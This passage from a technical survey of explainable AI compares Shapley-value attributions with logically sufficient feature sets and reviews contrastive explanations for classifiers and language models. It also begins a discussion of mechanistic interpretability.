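A set of features *S* is sufficient exactly when it "hits" every reversing set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. If *S* misses a reversing set, we can change the decision without changing any feature in *S*, so *S* is not sufficient. Conversely, if *S* is not sufficient, some input agrees with *x* on *S* but gets a different decision. The features on which that input differs from *x* include a reversing set, which *S* misses. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the reversing sets, and vice versa. For the approved applicant, a hitting set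 must include income and either debt or history, which gives the two abductive explanations in the table. The same features therefore appear in both lists, so an irrelevant feature plays no part in guaranteeing the decision or in any minimal way of changing it.

### Scores that disagree with relevance

Debt and history are irrelevant to the rejected applicant's decision, yet their Shapley values are −1/24 and +2/24. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give an example with the same three scores, written as decimals. They consider it a defect of the Shapley value that irrelevant features get nonzero scores, and think it worse when a relevant feature also scores zero.

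*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a small model with both defects. The model is a regression tree, which outputs a number after a series of tests on the features.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

For the input (1, 1), *x*₁ = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of *x*₂. So *x*₁ is relevant and *x*₂ is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 3/4. It becomes 1 if we fix *x*₁, 5/4 if we fix *x*₂, and 1 if we fix both. Adding *x*₁ raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding *x*₂ raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

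The same thing can happen with yes-or-no outputs. One classifier in *A Refutation* has four features and outputs 1 if the first two are both 1, or if the input is 0111 or 1010. For the input 0011 it outputs 0, and the abductive explanations are the feature sets {1, 2} and {2, 4}. The features' Shapley values are, in order, −1/8, −1/3, +1/12 and 0, so the irrelevant third feature has a positive score and the relevant fourth feature has a score of zero.

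### How common the disagreements are

To find out how often this happens, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features on all 16 inputs.

| What occurs for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
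| One irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and one relevant feature scores zero | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate how common the last two cases are, because a function counts if the case occurs on even one of its 16 inputs. The researchers list 5,728 instances of the combined defect among more than a million function-input pairs, or fewer than one in 180. Most of the functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that no one would train a model to compute.

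They therefore also trained decision trees on six public data sets with six to ten features each. The first two cases occurred in all six, and the last two in none. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the data set. For one input with nine features, the six lowest-ranked features were all relevant, and two of the top three were irrelevant. These rankings come from exact Shapley values. SHAP's estimates gave the same order of features for only 3.5% of the 3,200 inputs.

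Later papers extend the counterexamples but don't estimate how often they arise in practice. *A Refutation* proves that counterexamples exist for any number of features above two or three. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add counterexamples for classifiers with more than two classes. Létoffé and colleagues give a continuous model with limits on how steeply its output can change, in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2. Shapley values therefore don't always reflect whether a feature is relevant, but the evidence about trained models comes from small trees.

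### Whether the scores were meant to measure relevance

The case against Shapley values assumes, as *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) explicitly states, that if the values correctly capture the importance of features, they should be tightly connected to the features that logical methods select. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the concept is "fundamentally flawed", and suggests that the flaw comes from counting groups of features that should play no part in an explanation.

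A defender of the Shapley value can reject the premise, because the value divides up the difference between an output and the average output on a baseline, and an irrelevant feature can contribute to that difference. In the regression tree, someone who knows only that *x*₂ = 1 should expect a higher output than someone who knows nothing. Once she learns that *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ no longer matters. The Shapley value averages over both situations, while relevance depends only on which features can guarantee the decision, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

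This reply also answers an argument from the Shapley value's axioms. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier researchers who promised that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would score zero. The axiom behind that promise applies only to features that never change the value of any coalition. Since *x*₂ changes one, the axiom doesn't require it to score zero. A feature that the model ignores scores zero under the uniform baseline and is also irrelevant, so the two measures agree on such features.

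Part of the disagreement also comes from the scale of the output. Relevance depends only on whether the output is 1, so 3/2 and −1/2 count the same, whereas the Shapley value depends on their sizes. If we recode the tree's output as 1 when it is 1 and 0 otherwise, *x*₁ scores 1/2 and *x*₂ scores 0, which agrees with relevance. The four-feature classifier's outputs are already 0 and 1, so recoding changes nothing and its disagreement comes entirely from averaging.

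Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two measures are just different. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance, and support this with adversarial examples, which are changed inputs that get a different output. An adversarial example with no unnecessary changes never alters an irrelevant feature. But the features it alters are a reversing set by definition, so this restates the definition of relevance and gives no independent evidence that importance should follow relevance.

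Their objection is much stronger against how people use the scores. The rejected applicant could take her debt's score of −1/24 to mean that high debt contributed to the rejection, although her low income was enough to cause it whatever her debts were. An analyst who drops every feature with a score of zero could drop one that the decision depends on. The counterexamples show that both inferences are invalid, even if the Shapley value is a good measure of what it is defined to measure.

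### Attribution scores built from sufficient sets

The critics have since moved closer to the defenders. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that explainable AI can keep Shapley values if it changes the definition of the game. The new game, which Létoffé and colleagues describe in their 2026 overview, replaces the average output with a test of sufficiency:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the decision}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

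A feature's score is then the share of all possible feature orderings in which adding that feature makes the set sufficient to fix the decision. Political scientists use the same calculation to measure a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

For the rejected loan applicant, income scores 1 and the other two features score 0. For the approved applicant, income completes a sufficient set in the four of six orders where it does not come first, so it scores 2/3. Debt and history score 1/6 each. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works for outputs that aren't numbers, such as the names of diseases.

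A reader still cannot tell from the new scores which sets of features are sufficient. Like ordinary Shapley values for a decision, the scores are the same for "*A* or *B*" as for "*A* and *B*". They are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the decision.

These scores also ignore how often an exception arises. Suppose a lender rejects every applicant with a low income unless the form carries a special code, which one form in 10,000 does. For an ordinary rejected applicant, the low income and the missing code are both needed to guarantee the rejection, so each scores 1/2. If half of all applicants have low incomes, the code is independent of income, and rejection is coded as 1, the ordinary Shapley values are about 0.5 for income and less than 0.0001 for the code. The ordinary values are more useful for learning what usually separates rejected applicants from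 others, but anyone who needs a guarantee has to know about the code.

Létoffé and colleagues implement the new scores in nuSHAP, a program that estimates them by sampling. For complex models, it tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if no sampled input that matches the explained input on those features gets a different decision. This makes the test fast but weakens the guarantee. In an image with hundreds of pixels, a small set may pass only because no other image in the sample has the same values for those pixels.

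They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap between the two rankings from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top features. The mean overlap was below 0.5 for most of the data sets and zero for the digits, but it was 0.84 for one table and about 0.7 for another, so their phrase "essentially no correlation" is too strong. We also can't tell from this comparison which ranking is better, since the two programs measure different things. nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per input on the tables. On the digits it took 49 seconds, compared with 281 for SHAP.

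There are other ways to build scores from logical explanations. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values* suggests listing every abductive explanation and ranking features by how often each one appears in them, with more weight on shorter explanations. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) cites work by Biradar and colleagues that applies several indices of voting power to features.

### The price of a guarantee

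We can find one abductive explanation in a modest number of steps by starting with all the features, which are always sufficient together, and trying to drop them one at a time. We put a feature back if the decision can change without it. For the rejected applicant, we can drop debt and history but not income. For the approved applicant, the result depends on the order. Dropping debt first leaves {income, history}, and dropping history first leaves {income, debt}.

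Each step requires proof that no combination of the dropped features changes the decision, and for a neural network this proof can take a great deal of computation. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder still, because it means determining whether any abductive explanation contains the feature. Huang and Marques-Silva note that this can be done in polynomial time for decision trees, so the work grows manageably with the size of the tree. In general the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Any score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant is at least as hard to compute, because its value shows whether the feature is relevant.

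Such results describe the worst case, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn against using them to judge what is feasible in practice. They report that better algorithms and hardware have made one major family of solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

Finding sufficient sets of features has become feasible for neural networks only recently, and only for small ones. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) finds minimal sufficient sets in pictures of traffic signs, using the fact that successive queries to the solver differ only in which features they hold fixed. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of a related kind for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set. Exact methods are intractable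 for this network, so FAME calculates bounds on its possible outputs. The resulting sets can be larger than necessary, and the method includes a way to measure how much larger they might be in the worst case.

Some guarantees for networks are also narrower than the definition above. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* defines sufficiency with a limit on how much the other features may change. A set of pixels that guarantees a label under slight changes to the rest of the picture may not guarantee it if someone replaces the background.

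Even a correct explanation can be too long to read. Suppose a model approves applicants with at least 60 of 100 favourable features, and an applicant has 70. Every abductive explanation lists 60 of those 70, and there are about 400 billion possible lists. All 70 features are relevant and none is necessary. A Shapley attribution with a uniform baseline gives the 70 favourable features the same positive score and the other 30 the same negative score, which describes this model much better than any of the lists.

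The guarantee also covers inputs that never occur. Suppose a clinic's software recommends a scan if a patient's record says both "pregnant" and "female". The only abductive explanation of a recommendation contains both entries, because the software would not recommend a scan for a record that said "pregnant" and "male". If the guarantee had to hold only for records that can occur, the explanation would shrink to "pregnant", since that entry is enough among real patients.

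But this restriction raises the same dispute as conditional Shapley values. Suppose again that a model returns *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, and that *x*₂ is always a copy of *x*₁ in the data. Only *x*₁ is relevant if we consider all possible inputs. If we consider only the inputs that occur, knowing *x*₂ is also enough to guarantee the output, so *x*₂ becomes relevant even though the model never uses it.

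## Whether attributions can explain why one output was given rather than another

The rule "if income is low, reject" guarantees the applicant's rejection, but it doesn't explain why the lender rejected her rather than referring her file to a clerk. Philosophers call the rejection the fact and the referral the foil.

### Fact and foil

The same event can need different explanations, depending on the foil, the alternative it is contrasted with. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked him why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

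Under Lipton's Difference Condition, the answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must be a cause of P that has no counterpart in the actual history of not-Q. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker condition, that the cause of P would not have been part of the history of Q if Q had happened. In his example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, this answer would still meet Lewis's condition, since the Monash invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would fail Lipton's condition, because both places would have sent an invitation.

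One objection is that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a longer fact. Lipton replied that answering the second question takes much more, because it requires full explanations of both P and not-Q. Miller illustrates the difference with a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can't list all the causes of the label "bee". But she can explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly", because a fly has two wings.

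Miller uses this distinction to argue that a full attribution lists the causes of an output without selecting the ones that separate it from the foil, the alternative being asked about. Suppose a program correctly labels a picture of a crow. A good attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, which all contributed to the label. But if someone asks why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", most of that list is useless, since a magpie also has a beak, feathers, wings and feet. A better answer would mention the magpie's white colouring. Miller adds that people usually ask about close alternatives, so "rather than a magpie" is a more likely question than "rather than an emu", and the list of differences is usually short.

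### Miller's structural model

Miller uses a structural causal model to make Lipton's condition precise. His labelling program follows the table below and outputs "unknown" for any animal that doesn't match a row.

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

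For a picture of a bee, all five features are causes of the label, because changing any one of them changes the output. A contrastive cause is a pair of lists, one with the actual values of some variables and one with alternative values for the same variables. The pair must meet five conditions:

- The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
- The alternative values are at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
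- The two lists have no value in common.
- Nobody could add another variable to the lists without breaking one of the other conditions.

For "bee rather than fly", the actual values are a stinger and four wings, and the alternative values are no stinger and two wings. The fourth condition excludes the legs and eyes because bees and flies do not differ in them. Miller proves that switching to a full, consistent set of alternative values produces the foil. In this example, removing the stinger and two wings gives "fly", while removing only the two wings gives "unknown".

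A contrastive explanation must also tell the questioner something new. If she already knows that the animal has a stinger, the explanation can mention only the wings. Miller's definition therefore depends on what the questioner believes, which an attribution method does not take into account. The definition also requires variables such as "number of wings". An image classifier receives pixels, so someone would first have to work out which parts of its computation, if any, represent wings.

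### Attributing the difference between two scores

Defenders of attribution can answer Miller's criticism by changing what the method explains. A classifier usually scores every label and chooses the one with the highest score. We can attribute the score for "crow" minus the score for "magpie", rather than the score for "crow" alone. Features that support both labels equally then cancel out.

Suppose a model has two features. The first, *x*₁, is 1 if the bird has wings built for flight, and the second, *x*₂, is 1 if its plumage is dark all over. The scores are

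$$\text{crow}=2x_1+x_2,\qquad \text{magpie}=2x_1-x_2,\qquad \text{emu}=x_2$$

The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Question | Quantity to attribute | Score of *x*₁ (wings) | Score of *x*₂ (dark plumage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why "crow"? | 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Why "crow" rather than "magpie"? | 2*x*₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Why "crow" rather than "emu"? | 2*x*₁ | 2 | 0 |

The plain attribution ranks wings first, which is the wrong answer for someone who expected a magpie. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give the numbers in the table. With either method, the scores for the difference between two outputs equal one output's scores minus the other's. The plain attribution for "magpie" is (2, −1), and subtracting it from (2, 1) gives (0, 2). A user who already has an attribution for every label can therefore answer any contrastive question of this kind without running the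 model again.

*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022), a survey, classifies contrastive methods as a third family of attribution, alongside gradient-based methods and methods that alter the input. The calculation above suggests a different classification, because methods in either of the other two families can also change the target.

The new target does not match Miller's definition exactly. If wings counted 3 towards "crow" and 2 towards "magpie", they would score 1 in the contrast, although both birds have them and Miller's fourth condition would exclude them. The new target also produces an attribution when the foil is impossible. This model never scores "magpie" above "crow" when both features are limited to 0 and 1, yet the attribution is still (0, 2). Miller says the right response to a question about an impossible foil is to point out that it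 is impossible.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about predicting the effect of a change in a feature also applies to the difference between two scores if the model is flexible enough, because that difference is itself a function of the input.

### Projecting onto the direction that separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the same idea inside neural networks that classify text. The network's earlier layers turn a text into a vector *h*. The final layer has a vector *w* for each label, and the label's score is the dot product of *w* and *h*. If we treat the two bird features as *h*, the method works as follows:

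1. Subtract the foil's vector from the fact's to get the direction *u*. For "crow" and "magpie", this is (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2).
2. Project *h* onto *u*, which keeps only the part of *h* that lies along this direction:

$$C(h)=\frac{u\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,h$$

   In the example, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1).
3. Remove a possible cause from the input or from *h*, for example by masking a phrase, and repeat the calculation.
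4. Compare the fact's share of the probability before and after the removal, counting only the fact and the foil:

$$\delta=\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}}}-\frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}}+q_{\text{foil}}}$$

Here *p* is the probabilities before the removal and *q* is the probabilities after it. When scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, the crow's share against the magpie is 0.88. Setting dark plumage to 0 reduces the share to 0.50, so δ is 0.38, while setting wings to 0 leaves it unchanged. With "emu" as the foil, the effects of the two features are swapped.

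The projection lowers the scores for "crow" and "magpie" from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1. The gap between them stays at 2, and the fact's share doesn't change either. The projection is useful because it isolates the part of the network's internal representation that determines which of the two labels scores higher.

Jacovi and colleagues can also keep the cause fixed and ask which foil it helps the model rule out. They tried this on a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had shown that such models tend to answer "implies" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap from *h*. The share for "implies" fell by 0.433 against "neutral" but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". The overlap therefore helped the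 model rule out "neutral" but hardly affected its choice between implication and contradiction, a difference that a single importance score for "implies" would not have revealed.

Their technique removes only information that a linear calculation can detect in *h*. If removing a concept has no effect, this shows at most that the final layer did not use it. An earlier layer may have used it.

### Contrastive scores for language models

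A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary attributions mix the evidence for many decisions, including the choice of grammatical form and of meaning. For example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Contrastive explanations compare "barking" with one alternative at a time. They suggest that "dog" made the model prefer "barking" to "crying", and that "stop" made it prefer "barking" to "walking".

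Yin and Neubig adapt three existing methods. In the formulas below, *q*(*t*) is the model's output for the token it chose, *q*(*f*) is its output for the foil, and *x*ᵢ is the vector that represents input word *i*. The contrastive version of gradient × input is

$$S_i=\nabla_{x_i}\bigl[q(t)-q(f)\bigr]\cdot x_i$$

The gradient measures how the gap between the two outputs responds to small changes in the word's vector. Multiplying it by the vector also takes the word's actual value into account. The erasure method replaces the word's vector with zeros and runs the model again. If *q*₋ᵢ is the output without word *i*, the score is

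$$S_i=\bigl[q(t)-q_{-i}(t)\bigr]-\bigl[q(f)-q_{-i}(f)\bigr]$$

A positive score means that erasing the word hurts the chosen token more than the foil.

The remaining method, gradient norm, adds up the absolute values of the gradient. With this method, we have to subtract one output from the other before taking absolute values. In the bird example, the gradients are (2, 1) for "crow" and (2, −1) for "magpie". Their absolute values are the same, so subtracting those would give (0, 0), while the contrastive gradient norm gives (0, 2).

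To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The word "teenagers" determines which is correct, so a good explanation should rank it highly. They averaged the inverse of its rank, which gives 1 if a method always ranks the right word first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. For sentences of this type, the contrastive version of gradient × input scored 0.86 on GPT-2, compared with 0.50 for the standard version.

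The contrastive version did worse on some other types. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", for example, the word "this" rules out "mice", and the result for gradient × input on sentences of this type fell from 0.98 to 0.51. The deciding word in these sentences comes directly before the predicted one, where ordinary attribution tends to put the highest score anyway. Across all types, contrastive methods generally did better, and Yin and Neubig found that the advantage usually grew with the distance between the two words.

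### Evidence from readers

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do. They recruited ten graduate students in machine learning and chose 20 pairs of easily confused words, such as "black" and "green". Each student saw 40 sentences for each of ten pairs. For every sentence, the student read the text that GPT-2 had received and said which of the two words the model gave a higher probability. For each word pair, the researchers randomly chose one of four types of explanation or none. The model's prediction was correct in half of the sentences, so students could not do well by simply giving the right answer.

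| Explanation shown | Accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Adding the contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for both methods. Yin and Neubig estimate the same effect after allowing for differences between students and word pairs, with a *p*-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The accuracies above suggest that contrast helped most when the language model was wrong, but in their statistical analysis it helped only when the language model was right. Students called contrastive erasure useful 65% of the time and ordinary erasure 47% of the time, a much larger gain than the one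 in accuracy.

The task also favoured contrastive explanations, because the foil was always the other word on the screen. These results therefore provide little evidence about explanations in which the software has to infer the foil.

### Why a choice between two labels can hide the difference

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found much less difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations. When a model classified film reviews as positive or negative, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) ranked almost the same words highest for both kinds of explanation. Agreement between the two sets of words was 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

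Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two labels, an ordinary attribution already weighs the evidence for one label against the only alternative. The way such classifiers learn explains why. Each training step changes the final layer's vectors for the two labels by equal and opposite amounts, because the two probabilities must sum to one. If the vectors start out small, the scores end up close to *s* and −*s*. The contrastive target is the difference between them, 2*s*, so using it doubles every attribution and leaves the ranking unchanged. A test on two labels therefore cannot show whether contrast matters when there are more than two.

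The researchers then used biographies of people in five medical occupations and encyclopedia articles about eight classes of animal. They compared the two kinds of explanation using rank correlation, which is 1 when the words are in the same order in both.

| Model | Biographies, 5 labels | Animals, 8 labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
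| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

The ranges cover three sizes of each model. T5 had the lowest correlations in most of these comparisons, and it alone wrote its label as text, choosing from a whole vocabulary. This fits Yin and Neubig's claim that contrast is most useful when there are many possible outputs. But RoBERTa's explanations were more alike with eight labels than with five, so the number of labels isn't the only factor. Eberle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation were more similar when the model was more certain of its answer. They caution that data sets with hundreds of closely related labels might give different results.

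They also asked people to mark the words that explained the occupation in 100 biographies. Some were asked why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The contrastive question led people to mark four words on average instead of eight. In one surgeon's biography, they left out "medical degree", which would fit a physician equally well. But people asked different questions agreed with each other about as much as people asked the same question, and the models' contrastive explanations matched people's contrastive answers no better than the models' ordinary explanations did.

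Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*. They asked ten people to answer 100 common-sense questions and explain their reasoning in their own words. Without being told to, people explicitly compared the right answer with the wrong one in 76% of the examples from one data set and 64% from another. Each question came with two possible answers, whereas the plain question about a surgeon named no alternative, so people may be more likely to contrast when they are given the foil.

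### Tests on the failures of language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply contrastive attribution to mistakes that language models make in standard tests. To investigate why a model produced a wrong token rather than one that would have led to a correct result, they attribute the difference between the two tokens' scores with a version of LRP designed for language models.

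The researchers first have to find both the wrong token and its foil. They define the wrong token as the earliest one at which the output leaves a correct path. Four language models each propose a candidate, and people check the cases where at least two candidates match. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that puts the output back on a correct path when it replaces the wrong token. The researchers also require the wrong token's score to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the foil's probability.

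| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks for AI agents | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about one failure in five yielded a pair. Some failures have several plausible places where things went wrong, or none. Tan and colleagues kept the rule that the foil must rescue the output because they wanted pairs they could be confident about. They conclude that the attributions were informative for some of the failures they analysed, but that the method is "not universally applicable". Their models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger models may fail differently.

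Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for a language model has no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the score to explain, what to hold fixed, the target output, the process that generates it and the features that can receive credit. Choosing a foil changes the score but leaves the other choices open, so a pair of tokens doesn't fully define the question.

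In one of Nguyen's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When it chooses "noir", its input includes the words "Le chien est", which it has already written, and an ordinary attribution gives them most of the credit. If only the words of the prompt can receive credit, "black" receives the most. In an experiment with 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen warns against concluding from such a result that the prompt did not matter.

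A well-chosen foil might solve part of this problem. "Le chien est" fits "blanc" (white) as well as "noir", so contrasting "noir" with "blanc" should shift credit to "black". If the foil is the feminine "noire", credit should go to "Le" and "chien", which are masculine.

### Choosing the foil and the difference to report

The input does not specify which alternative the questioner has in mind. The software could use the label with the second-highest score, but the questioner may have expected something else. For example, a rejected loan applicant could be asking why the application was rejected rather than approved, or why it was rejected rather than referred to a clerk.

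The choice of foil can also hide a cause. Suppose that belonging to a certain ethnic group adds 1 to a model's scores for rejection and referral, and nothing to its score for approval. An attribution for "rejected rather than referred" assigns ethnicity 0, while one for "rejected rather than approved" assigns it 1. An auditor should therefore compare the decision with every alternative, whereas the applicant needs the comparison she asked about. A logical explanation of "why not another output?" allows any alternative, so it requires no choice of foil, but it doesn't answer a question about a particular one.

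Some contrastive questions instead compare two actual cases, such as why a lender rejected an applicant but approved her neighbour. Miller treats these as a separate kind of question because both outcomes happened. An attribution can address this one by using the neighbour's file as the baseline. The Shapley values then sum to the difference between the two decisions, and any entry that is the same in both files scores 0. This selects differences between the files, much as Lipton's condition requires, without changing the target.

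Even with the right foil, the two cases may differ in many ways. A photograph of a crow differs from one of a magpie in thousands of pixels, and Lipton's condition doesn't rank these differences. An attribution ranks features by how much they contribute to the gap between the scores. On Miller's account, an explanation should instead cite what the questioner doesn't already know, which may be a feature with a low attribution score.

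The most helpful difference may not be in the input. One question that Paranjape and colleagues used describes someone who has a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants a sweeter snack and eats one of the two. A person explains the answer "raisins" by saying that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet. An attribution could highlight the word "sweeter", but not the fact that peanuts are salty, because that isn't in the text. Paranjape and colleagues instead had a language model complete sentences such as "Peanuts are … while raisins are …" and gave the result to a second model that chose the answer. People judged these explanations more useful for solving the tasks than the output of an earlier method that used general clarifying questions.

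## Whether attributions can explain how a model computes its output

The engineer who asks how the lender's program reached a decision wants to know which steps it followed. Most attribution methods compare only inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish between programs that give the same output for every input but follow different steps.

### The argument from equal functions

The lender could run either of two programs, with favourable values again coded as 1 and unfavourable ones as 0:

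- The nested program computes *income* AND (*debt* OR *history*). It checks whether debt or history is favourable, then combines the answer with income.
- The two-route program computes (*income* AND *debt*) OR (*income* AND *history*). It checks two separate routes to approval and approves the applicant if either is open.

Both programs produce the same decision for all eight profiles. Any method that uses only inputs and outputs, such as the Shapley value, therefore gives both programs the same scores, so a reader cannot tell from the scores which program ran.

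The difference matters when something breaks. Both programs normally approve an applicant with a high income, low debt and a long history. If a fault sets the nested program's result for debt and history to 0, that program rejects her, but if a fault closes one route in the two-route program, the other route still approves her.

Integrated Gradients may seem to be an exception to the argument, because its scores can differ between the two programs. The earlier formula for the lender's rule, *income* × (*debt* + *history* − *debt* × *history*), follows the nested program. Translating the two-route program in the same way gives *income* × *debt* + *income* × *history* − *income*² × *debt* × *history*. For the approved applicant and a baseline of zeros, income, debt and history score 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 under the nested formula, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 under the two-route formula.

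These scores differ because Integrated Gradients uses inputs between 0 and 1, where the two formulas can give different outputs, even though they agree when every input is 0 or 1. With all three inputs at 1/2, for example, the outputs are 0.375 and 0.4375. If we drop the square from the two-route formula, it agrees with the nested one everywhere and the scores are the same, even though the program still multiplies income into each route separately.

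### Methods that read the internal layers

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and a related method called DeepLIFT do use a network's internals. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, then passes the differences back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer. Sundararajan and his co-authors showed that these methods can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. One of their examples uses the following pair, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

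$$\text{late: } \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$\text{early: } \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks always give the same output, but one subtracts 1 at the end and the other subtracts it from *x*₁ at the start. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, both output 1, and Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to *x*₁ and −0.5 to *x*₂ in both networks.

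DeepLIFT gives those scores only to the late network. There, *x*₁ adds 3 to the final unit's input and *x*₂ subtracts 1, raising that input from −1 to 1. The unit's output rises by only 1, half as much as its input, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions, to 1.5 and −0.5. In the early network, *x*₁ also rises by 3, but the output of the unit that receives it rises by only 2. The final unit passes on its input unchanged, so the scores are 2 and −1.

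Sundararajan and his co-authors count this as a defect, since they want the scores to depend only on the function. To answer the engineer's question, the scores must depend partly on the network's internals, but that isn't enough. A reader who sees the scores 2 and −1 can't tell where the network subtracts 1, or whether it does, because DeepLIFT gives the same two scores to a network that computes ReLU(2*x*₁/3 − *x*₂). The premise of the equal-functions argument is therefore false for LRP and DeepLIFT, but its conclusion still holds for them, because their input scores leave out the steps in between.

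### What a mechanistic explanation of a network requires

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by four conditions on an explanation:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure for choosing words from the network's predictions.
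- It is ontic, meaning that the parts it describes really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process from input to output step by step, without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong.

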